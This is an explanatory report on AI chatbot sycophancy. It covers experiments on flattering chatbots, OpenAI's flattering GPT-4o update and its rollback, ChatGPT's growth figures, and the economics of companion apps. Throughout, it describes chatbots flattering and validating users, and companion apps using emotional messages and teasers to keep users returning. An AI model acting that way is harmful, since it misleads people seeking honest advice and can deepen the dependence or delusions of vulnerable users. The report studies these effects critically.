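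### Three weeks of agreement

Most people who confide in a chatbot also have friends who can tell them when they are being unreasonable. One of the five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues was a three-week experiment on how talking to an AI affects those relationships. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group with no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. The topics were chosen so that the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

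People in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no worse.

The researchers think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A separate experiment with 592 people fits this explanation. After one sycophantic conversation, participants expected it to take more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them, and they felt less need to talk the problem through again.

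People in the sycophantic group were also nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. Commercially, friends and family are the chatbot's main competitors for such conversations, and people's preference for them had shrunk.

The researchers then asked another 500 participants to have short conversations with all three versions, without labels, and pick the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The sycophantic version was picked by 54.6%, compared with about 33% expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

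So some people can tell the difference when they see the versions side by side, but an ordinary user sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

### What users do when they notice

Some users test whether a chatbot is just agreeing with them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described giving ChatGPT business ideas they knew were bad to see whether it would object. Others asked a rival chatbot the same question, or reworded the question and saw the answer change.

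These checks take time, and users can test a chatbot with a bad idea only if they already know the idea is bad. The man with the bakery plan asked because he did not know whether his plan was bad.

Many of the users who noticed flattery tried to fix it themselves. About 8% of the discussion was about custom instructions, such as telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. Some learned to skip the compliments. Others switched to a competitor or stopped using AI for anything personal.

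OpenAI loses subscription revenue only when a subscriber cancels, and Reddit posts cannot show how many did. A subscriber who skims past the praise keeps paying, as does one who stops confiding in ChatGPT but still uses it for spreadsheets. Users were also divided on whether there was anything to fix. By the researchers' rough keyword counts, about 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and related behavior, and about 10% was positive.

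### Is validation just good service?

Someone could argue that a flattering chatbot is no more at fault than a bakery that sells cake to people who would be better off with salad, since adults are entitled to want comfort and to pay for it.

Some evidence supports this view. In the three-week experiment, people found sycophantic conversations more helpful than neutral ones and felt better after them. Noshin and colleagues found users who said validation had helped them recognize abuse or get through a mental health crisis. One commenter, who claimed to work in mental health, defended ChatGPT's affirming style as healing. Another compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the acceptance that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy.

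For someone who wants comfort, these are real benefits. But many people use a chatbot to find something out, and their measured outcomes are worse. In the number experiment, people who used the unmodified chatbot found the rule one-fifth as often as people who saw random sequences. The chatbot served users poorly when they didn't find the rule, even if they enjoyed the conversation.

The evidence on personal conflicts is less clear. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already judged that the person whose role the participant took was in the wrong, so participants who grew more confident moved away from the common view. In the live chats about real conflicts, some participants may have been right, and an AI that told them so may have helped them. The company's satisfaction scores also leave out the other person in the conflict, such as a friend who never gets an apology, because that person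 is not the chatbot's customer.

Over three weeks, feeling understood by the AI did not bring the wider benefits that researchers associate with support from other people. Participants who used the sycophantic AI did not feel more understood by the people around them or show more intellectual humility than those who used the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and nobody knows whether that gap would grow or shrink over a year.

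A developer cannot easily tell users who want an honest opinion from users who want a kind word. Someone who writes "Was I wrong to say that?" may want either one, and may be equally pleased with "No, you were right" either way.

### Would flattered users really come back?

Companies care most about what people do next month, but participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues stated only an intention to return, before they could find out whether the advice was any good. We cannot calculate from their answers how many people would renew a subscription.

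A woman who gets bad advice about her sister may blame the chatbot when her sister stops calling, and cancel her subscription. Or she may keep it only because the chatbot helps her write reports at work, in which case removing the flattery would cost the company very little.

The experiments offer limited and mixed evidence on whether people stay or leave. In the number experiment, 16.1% of people who saw random sequences left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The random-sequence version taught people the most but also had the highest dropout rate. In the three-week experiment, dropout did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging groups. Participants received a bonus for completing all 12 sessions, which would have kept some going whether or not they liked the AI.

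The 54.6% who picked the sycophantic version made a real choice, but they paid nothing for it and had spent only three turns with each version. Evidence about retention has to come from a product that people can stop using, such as ChatGPT before and after OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

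## ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026: usage before and after flattery was reduced

ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a company making a chatbot more flattering and then less flattering while its users were free to leave. OpenAI published two explanations of what went wrong, and journalists interviewed employees who knew the usage data. These accounts are the clearest sign so far that a flattering model can get users to return. But OpenAI did not publish retention figures for any version, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from flattery.

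### Training on millions of choices a day

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, traced part of the model's flattery to OpenAI's growing reliance on user feedback. According to the longer text reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, millions of times a day ChatGPT showed a user two answers and asked which was better, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the choices. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

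Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this training did little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put one of them anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots, people seemed to love it. The training also raised the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. One person who had worked on the model described the increase to Schechner and colleagues as "like a 'wow' bump".

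This claim about real usage comes from one unnamed person and includes no figures. It also covers everything users preferred about the answers, which may have included clearer writing as well as praise.

Like Chai, OpenAI could find out what users preferred without learning why. In August 2024, it released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer in experiments. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that it would like to describe exactly how the answers differed, but was still working out how to measure that.

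### HH wins its test

By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how this measure affected the next update.

Engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests of those on some users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees.

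Before a release, staff also did a "vibe check", talking with the model to see how it felt to use. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Managers followed the test results over the team's judgment.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, describes the decision in much the same way but reports a vaguer warning. It says that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had said the model felt "slightly" off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI did not yet require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

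OpenAI also explained how the training had gone wrong. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change looked useful by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small change in weights can be enough to make training favor flattery. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the ratings signal scores the flattering answer three points above the frank one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings signal has 20%, the frank answer scores 0.2 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). If the split is 70% to 30%, the frank answer scores 0.2 points lower (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3), and training favors the flattering one.

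### Why the winner failed in public

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25, and told users in its release notes that it had made "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Complaints started right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

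So people in the test came back more often to a model that the public was mocking within two days. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority while most users were content. OpenAI said it had monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, but it did not report that anyone had left. Three days is also too short to see many monthly subscribers cancel.

Another possible reason is that people began comparing answers. A tester who gets a compliment in private can believe it, but on social media he can see ChatGPT calling other users geniuses too. Du and colleagues had pointed out that usually only the user sees a chatbot's flattery, but millions of people saw ChatGPT's once it was publicly ridiculed.

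OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If so, some users who enjoyed HH during the test might have tired of it later. OpenAI withdrew HH before anyone could find out, so the test shows only that HH raised daily return during the test. It also cannot separate the effect of the flattery from the effects of the new memory features and improved problem-solving in the same update.

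### The version that came back

The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying, and GG was one of them. But GG was better at math, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

This matters for market discipline, because users could not choose the better coding without the flattery.

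The rollback is weak evidence of the commercial cost of reducing flattery, because it replaced a very flattering model with a somewhat less flattering one, which remained the default for more than three months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that during that time some people used ChatGPT for hours every day and came to believe, for example, that they could talk to spirits or were living in a simulation.

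### GPT-5 and the protests

The bigger change came on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. The company called the model "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it had reduced sycophancy and unhealthy emotional reliance.

Many users were upset. Some found the new model cold, and one told Altman on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off" someone they considered a friend. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours for people on paid plans, which started at $20 a month. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

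Users protested for practical reasons as well as the loss of warmth. OpenAI had removed several older models without warning, and people had built their work around them. Users also reported that GPT-5 made basic mistakes in math and logic. The system that was supposed to send each question to the right version of GPT-5 had failed for part of a day, which made the new model seem "way dumber", as Altman put it. Subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back may have wanted companionship, or just a more reliable chatbot.

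After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, only paying customers could use it. Some people presumably subscribed, or kept their subscriptions, to talk to it. That would be direct evidence that its personality brought in revenue, but OpenAI has not said how many people did so.

### From Code Orange to code red

OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red codes to show how urgently a product needs improvement, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT’s lead narrows*. It declared a code orange in the spring of 2025 to deal with sycophancy, and another in October to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

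Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced the October Code Orange to all employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

This is good evidence of what a senior manager believed, and Turley had access to usage data that outsiders don't have. But not connecting with users could mean that they returned less often, gave lower ratings, or complained. He may also have meant more than one version of GPT-5. OpenAI had updated the model again on October 3 to respond better to people in distress, and that may have changed its tone.

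Also in October, Altman said the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Users could choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky", and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

On December 1, Altman declared a code red, telling staff to put other projects on hold and improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the delayed projects included AI agents and advertising. OpenAI was therefore postponing a new source of revenue to make its chatbot more popular.

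In his memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena. Seven months after the rollback, the company was returning to the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o so flattering. OpenAI said it had changed its training to keep this feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced the feedback with expert review. Those safeguards could work, but OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives user feedback, which outsiders would need to know to judge.

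### The last users of GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The company said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers preferred its warmth and wanted more time to move their creative work to other models. It also said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

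Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) suggested in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that 0.1% of users was about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. That daily figure looks low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of hundreds of millions of users a day. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, the number would be about 800,000.

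Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so the share of them who used it is more useful commercially. ChatGPT had more than 50 million individual subscribers that month, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item citing Bloomberg. So between 0.2% and 1.6% of subscribers were using GPT-4o on a given day. Even if all of them had canceled, OpenAI would have kept at least 98% of its individual subscribers.

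The figure understates the demand for a warm or flattering chatbot. Free users had no access to GPT-4o, and subscribers had to turn on older models in their settings. OpenAI was also sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, so people who picked GPT-4o did not always get it. Anyone who liked its warmth could now get a warmer GPT-5.2. The small share shows that few subscribers insisted on GPT-4o by February, six months after most people had stopped using it.

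Retiring GPT-4o did no visible damage to sales. Some people may have left over it, but far more signed up. By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users. That is a rise of roughly 70% in ten months, even if the total includes business users, whom OpenAI had counted separately in February at more than 9 million.

### A personality that kept changing

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone through 2026, and its release notes show changes in both directions. In January it made the default personality more conversational. In February it made answers "more measured and grounded". In early March it cut unnecessary caveats.

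Two weeks later, OpenAI reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…". A chatbot can end an answer with such a phrase to get the user to write again, which could plausibly raise the number of messages. OpenAI did not explain the change or say how it affected usage.

In July, users complained about "bland" answers, as ThePrint's *Sam Altman takes responsibility for OpenAI struggles* (2026) reported, and Altman conceded that the company had not had its best twelve months. The August update moved further from flattery. According to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, the new version for subscribers corrected users when agreeing would mislead them.

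### Did less flattery slow ChatGPT's growth?

The public numbers are weekly user totals that OpenAI announces occasionally. The latest comes from IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview in which an OpenAI product manager said ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in two months. The growth rates in the table are rough because OpenAI rounds its numbers and the exact dates are not always clear.

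| Date | Weekly users | Approximate growth per month since the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | 500 million | | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | 700 million | 10% | VentureBeat |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 5 to 8% | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 3% | DoNews |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 2% | Asianet Newsable |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | 6% | IT之家 |

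ChatGPT grew fastest while GG was the default, and growth slowed after GPT-5 replaced it. At first glance, this suggests that reducing flattery hurt growth. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that The Information attributed the fall slowdown to both the reaction to GPT-5 and stronger competition.

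Competition is another plausible explanation for ChatGPT's slower growth. Google released a popular image generator, Nano Banana, in August 2025, the same month that GPT-5 came out. From August to November, ChatGPT's monthly users grew by about 6% while Gemini's grew by about 30%, according to HWSW's Hungarian article *Ismét szelet kapott a ChatGPT vitorlája*. People may have tried Gemini to make pictures, not because ChatGPT had become less warm, and many may have used both. Percentage growth also tends to slow as a product gets bigger.

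The later rows also do not fit a simple link between flattery and growth. Growth stayed slow through the first half of 2026, although OpenAI had made ChatGPT warmer again. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*, Altman told employees in February that ChatGPT was again growing by over 10% a month. At that rate, 900 million weekly users in February would have become roughly 1.5 to 1.6 billion by August, but the actual number was 1 billion.

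Growth then picked up after the August update, which made the chatbot more willing to correct people. OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats at the same time, as it announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), so the faster growth can't be credited to honesty. The cause of the slowdown after GPT-5 is similarly uncertain.

The total number of users is also a poor measure of retention. If 10 million people leave in a month and 15 million join, the total rises by 5 million, just as it would if nobody left and 5 million joined. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that the subscriber cancellation rate remained a challenge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the newspapers have published separate cancellation rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 users.

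OpenAI probably has data that would help show whether the colder personality drove people away. After August 2025, subscribers could go back to GPT-4o, but free users could not. If the colder personality was driving people away, departures among heavy GPT-4o users should have risen more for free users than for subscribers. Subscribers differ from free users in other ways, so an A/B test of warmer and cooler versions of the same model over several months would be better evidence.

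In at least one A/B test, people returned more often to a more flattering version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's managers thought a less validating version was hurting the product. Nobody has shown that differences in flattery caused either effect, or that flattery increased revenue.

### "Healthy engagement" and the users at risk

OpenAI says it is aiming for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wants to help users reach their goals. She said it also looks at whether users return, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

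This is a reasonable view of most users, since someone who returns every day for help with a spreadsheet is probably getting something out of it. But a person who returns because ChatGPT agrees that he has discovered a new kind of physics counts the same.

OpenAI had some evidence of this problem before HH. The company and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy or lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more, so this does not show that it harmed them. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks in very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea made no progress for months.

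In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people might be at risk. It published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

- About 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- About 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.
- A separate 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

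Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people more than once.

OpenAI warned that such rare cases are hard to count. A detector that wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms among a million users, more than the 700 people that 0.07% represents. It could also miss people who hide their distress. Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest 5 to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

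The estimates also cannot show whether flattery made things worse. Many of these people may have been ill before they used ChatGPT. And OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o. It did not publish a comparable figure for the spring, when the chatbot was most flattering and some of the cases behind later lawsuits occurred.

Still, the estimates suggest that ChatGPT could protect these users without losing many customers. Even if every user who showed signs of attachment had quit, it would have lost about 1 weekly user in 670, which is small beside a goal of 5% more daily users. Changing the tone for everyone is commercially much riskier, because it also affects people who are in no danger and simply like a friendly chatbot. A companion app could lose a much larger share of its users, because strongly attached people may be its main customers.

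## How companion chatbots earn money from emotional attachment

Companion apps sell a relationship with a character, so a user who feels nothing for the character has little reason to keep the app. The developer needs some users to form a bond and then pay to continue it. Judging by the companies' figures, this brings in far less money than the apps' popularity would suggest.

### From a free character to a payment

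Suppose a man downloads a companion app and starts talking to a free character. The company pays for the computing power behind every reply and earns little or nothing from advertisements. But the free stage gives him time to form a bond with the character before he sees a price. Two weeks later, he is deciding whether to pay for more of something he already likes. This should raise conversion, the share of free users who go on to pay.

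The app also stores what he tells it, so Mia's replies begin to mention his daughter's exams and his bad knee. A rival app may have a better character, but he would have to tell it everything again, and it still would not be Mia. Memory can therefore keep users from leaving even when the conversation is no better than a competitor's. Users of Microsoft's Zo, which kept almost no memory between sessions, had much less to lose by leaving. The Chinese developer MiniMax built a separate model, M2-her, for its companion apps Talkie, which it runs abroad, and Xingye, which it runs in China. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the model as designed for "more natural and personalized conversational experiences" and claims first place for it in a test of 100-turn dialogues.

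If the man stays away for three days, his phone may show a message from Mia asking how work went. A notification from a weather app brings him back only if he wants to know the weather, but this one works if he cares about Mia. Each return is another chance to show him an advertisement or offer him a subscription. If he already subscribes, the message reminds him of the character before he thinks of canceling. (Some apps also send emotional messages when a user tries to say goodbye.)

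Then comes the payment. Companion apps charge for several things, and each is worth more to someone who is attached:

- **More conversation.** According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, basic use of MiniMax's consumer apps is free with advertisements, and $9.99 a month removes the ads and adds unlimited messages. A limit on messages hardly matters to someone who sends five a week, but it matters a lot to someone who hits it halfway through a conversation with Mia.
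- **Intimacy.** Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, has offered friendship for free and charged for a romantic partner.
- **Voice and images.** A subscriber may get phone calls with the character or pictures of it.
- **Virtual items.** Users buy credits and spend them on gifts, outfits or extra features.

Virtual items can be an app's main source of revenue. Soul is a Chinese social app that people mainly use to meet each other, while AI suggests friends and conversation openers. Bamboo Works' *Soul App files for IPO* reports that "emotional value" services, such as avatars and virtual gifts, bring in more than 90% of its revenue. On Talkie and Xingye, credits and virtual items bring in only about 5%. One possible reason for the difference is that a gift on Soul can impress another person.

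Attachment plausibly leads to payment in this way, but outsiders have little data on how much it adds at each stage. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues found that a relationship-seeking AI made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but participants were not asked to pay for it.

### What a longer stay is worth

A company can estimate what attachment is worth with a simple formula:

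lifetime value = monthly margin / monthly churn

The monthly margin is what a subscriber pays each month minus the cost of serving them. The formula assumes that the same fraction of subscribers, c (the churn rate), leaves every month. Out of 100 people who pay in the first month, 100 × (1 − c) pay in the second, 100 × (1 − c)² in the third, and so on. The total averages 1/c payments per subscriber, so 20% churn means five payments and 10% churn means ten.

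The table applies this to an invented $10 subscription.

| Subscriber | Computing cost per month | Monthly churn | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | $3 | 20% | $35 |
| Attached, with the same usage | $3 | 10% | $70 |
| Attached, with heavier usage | $6 | 10% | $40 |

Halving churn doubles the subscriber's value, but most of the gain disappears if the attached subscriber also sends many more messages. At a computing cost of $6.50 a month, the attached subscriber would be worth $35, the same as the casual one, and at any higher cost the casual one would be worth more. Under a flat fee, attachment is profitable because people stay longer, while extra messages only add costs, so the most profitable subscriber is attached but sends few messages.

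Churn also limits what a company can spend on finding customers. Suppose advertising costs $50 for each new subscriber. A casual subscriber yields a total margin of only $35, and an attached subscriber with heavier usage yields $40, so neither covers the cost of advertising. An attached subscriber with ordinary usage covers it in the twelfth month.

If attachment also raises conversion, the two effects multiply. When 20 of every 1,000 free users subscribe and each is worth $35, the company earns $700. When 30 subscribe and each is worth $70, it earns $2,100. The company still has to use some of that $2,100 to pay for the conversations of the 970 people who never subscribe, some of whom may be as attached as the subscribers.

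### What Talkie and Xingye earn

The best public figures come from MiniMax, which had to disclose its finances to list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its prospectus gives separate figures for Talkie and Xingye, which the company describes as an entertainment platform with "emotionally responsive" themes and characters. The table compares the first nine months of two years. The 2024 financial figures are unaudited.

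| Talkie and Xingye | January to September 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 55.1 million | 51.0 million |
| Average monthly users | 12.4 million | 20.1 million |
| People who paid at least once | 489,000 | 1.39 million |
| Revenue from advertising | $9.9 million | $11.2 million |
| Revenue from subscriptions | $2.9 million | $6.6 million |
| Revenue from credits and virtual items | $0.7 million | $1.0 million |
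| Average spending per paying user | $7 | $5 |

MiniMax's companion apps brought in $18.75 million over nine months in 2025, or about 10 cents a month for each active user. Advertisers supplied 60% of that. Across all of MiniMax's consumer products, revenue averaged $15 per paying user, but higher spending on its other products raised that figure. Hailuo AI, which makes videos, took in $56 per paying user, about ten times as much as the companion apps.

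Very few users paid anything. The 1.39 million payers were about 0.9% of the 147.1 million accounts and devices that had ever used the apps, though many of those users had left before 2025. Payers were at most 2.7% of the people who used the apps during those nine months, since 51 million users joined in that time alone. Payers supplied 40% of the revenue.

MiniMax's paying users nearly tripled while its average monthly users rose by about 60%, so a larger share of users paid. Each payer spent less, however, so revenue from users only doubled. MiniMax might have become better at turning attached users into subscribers, or it might have offered cheaper plans to people who were only mildly interested.

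These revenues barely covered the cost of running the products. MiniMax reported a gross margin of 4.7% across its consumer products in the first nine months of 2025, meaning that 4.7% of revenue was left after the direct costs of providing them. Its enterprise business had a gross margin of 69.4%. Computing power to run its models made up 93% of the company's direct costs.

MiniMax did not give a margin for the companion apps alone, but its consumer figures for January to September 2024 provide a close estimate. Talkie and Xingye brought in all of the company's consumer revenue in that period, and the consumer gross margin was −23.5%. The company therefore spent about $1.24 for each dollar of consumer revenue, before paying for research or marketing. Some of that cost came from a free general chatbot, so the companion apps may have had a slightly better margin.

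Promoting the consumer products also cost $36.2 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about 37 cents for each new user. Talkie and Xingye earned about the same amount for each new user they gained. The comparison is rough, because the promotion budget covered every consumer product and some people found the apps without advertising, but it suggests that little revenue was left to pay for computing.

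Companion apps supplied 64% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024, but their contribution since then is harder to determine. Consumer revenue doubled to $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to the company's unaudited *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). MiniMax credited higher engagement, greater willingness to pay and the growth of Hailuo AI and other products, but didn't say how much came from the companion apps. Consumer products fell to 37% of total revenue, from 70% a year earlier, as the enterprise business grew. Most of the company's growth since 2024 has come from products other than the companion apps.

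### Character.AI's computing bill

Character.AI is an American app on which people talk with fictional characters, many made by other users. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, and the court papers are the clearest evidence so far of what long conversations cost.

Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to a Reuters report repeated in Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. That averages about $7 million a month. Combined revenue from subscriptions and advertising peaked at $5.3 million in August, less than the average monthly computing bill. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

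Users sometimes talked with characters for hours, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment* (2026), a Romanian article on the filing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) also attributes the company's trouble to computing costs that rise with every conversation. The company had the problem shown in the third row of the invented example on a large scale, and its free users made it worse.

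Character.AI tried to earn more from this use by introducing advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertising revenue grew fivefold in 13 months, from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month. By then, ads were bringing in nearly half of what the company earned in its best month. Ads earn the company some money from an extra hour of conversation, but it was still losing $8 million a month.

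The company also tried to spend less by cutting staff, using simpler models for some conversations and limiting how much people could use the app. Playtech reports that users noticed the limits and the changed models. Using simpler models is an awkward way for a companion app to save money, because it may change the character that someone is attached to. Salaries and benefits came to about $2.5 million a month, which was less than the company was losing, so cutting staff alone could not have ended the losses.

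Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company can fail even when people spend hours a day with its product. Companionship could still be profitable, since Character.AI also had legal costs, and a company with cheaper models or higher prices might survive on the same users.

Disney, the first known bidder for Character.AI, offered $20 million to license some of its technology and separately offered jobs to 66 employees, whose pay would total $60 million a year. Disney did not offer to pay for Character.AI's users. Character.AI was given until December 17 to find a buyer, so someone may still pay for its users' attachment.

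### Chai, Replika and the size of the market

Chai Research claimed in its press release *CHAI AI Dominates Social AI Vertical with 3X Growth* (2026) that its annual recurring revenue grew from $20 million at the start of 2025 to $58 million at the end. The headline of a later Chai release put the figure at $70 million. Annual recurring revenue usually means the latest month's recurring revenue multiplied by 12, so it isn't what the company earned over the year. These figures are unaudited, and the first release gives no profit or churn figure.

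Chai said it had spent heavily on attracting "high-value, highly engaged users" and expected to recover the cost of acquiring a customer in less than a year. In the invented example, that is possible only if subscribers stay for a long time and don't use too much computing power. Chai has worked on both by training for retention and running small, cheap models. If its claims are accurate, it may be the best example of a company that makes money from attachment, although its experiments never established that attachment was the reason people came back.

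Replika's developer is a private company and does not publish accounts. Its figures would be better evidence of how much money emotional attachment earns, because Replika is closer to a pure relationship product than the others are.

| App | Monthly revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye | $2.1 million on average, January to September 2025 | Stock exchange filing |
| Character.AI | $5.3 million in August 2026, its best month | Bankruptcy papers, as reported by the press |
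| Chai | $4.8 million at the end of 2025 | The company's own unaudited claim |
| Replika | Not public | |

The companion chatbot industry is small. Sacra estimates the whole market at $120 million, growing by 88% a year, and ranks Talkie, Character.AI and Replika as the top three. The figures in the table add up to about $146 million a year, even without Replika. That sum is crude because the figures come from different dates, but Sacra's estimate is probably out of date or leaves out some kinds of revenue, such as advertising.

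### Most users leave

Most users of companion apps don't stay. This is an objection to the claim that the apps profit from attachment, because users would be expected to stay if the apps were good at forming bonds.

MiniMax's figures indicate that more than a quarter of the monthly users of its companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, leave each month. The apps averaged 14.7 million monthly users over all of 2024 and 12.4 million over its first nine months, which implies about 21.6 million in the last three. In the first nine months of 2025 they averaged 20.1 million, although 51 million new users joined, about 5.7 million a month. Since the number of active users did not grow, about as many people must have left as joined. The true share who leave may be somewhat lower, because MiniMax counts devices and accounts, so someone who buys a new phone can count as a new user.

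Even people who paid mostly didn't pay for long. At Sacra's price of $9.99 a month, nine months of Talkie would cost about $90, but the average payer spent only $5. Users spent $7.6 million in total, enough to cover nine months at that price for at most about 84,000 people, or 6% of payers. The number of long-term subscribers could be higher if many of them had discounts or paid lower prices in China, but they were still probably a small minority.

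However, an app with high average churn can still have a strong hold on a few people. Suppose 1,000 people join an app, of whom 900 use it casually and 100 become attached. Half of the casual users leave each month, but only 5% of the attached users do.

| Months after joining | Casual users left | Attached users left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 450 | 95 | 545 |
| 6 | 14 | 74 | 88 |
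| 12 | 0 | 54 | 54 |

After six months, 91% of users have left, but 84% of those who remain are attached. Attached users are only a tenth of all users, but they will account for more than half of the total months spent on the app (2,000 of 3,800).

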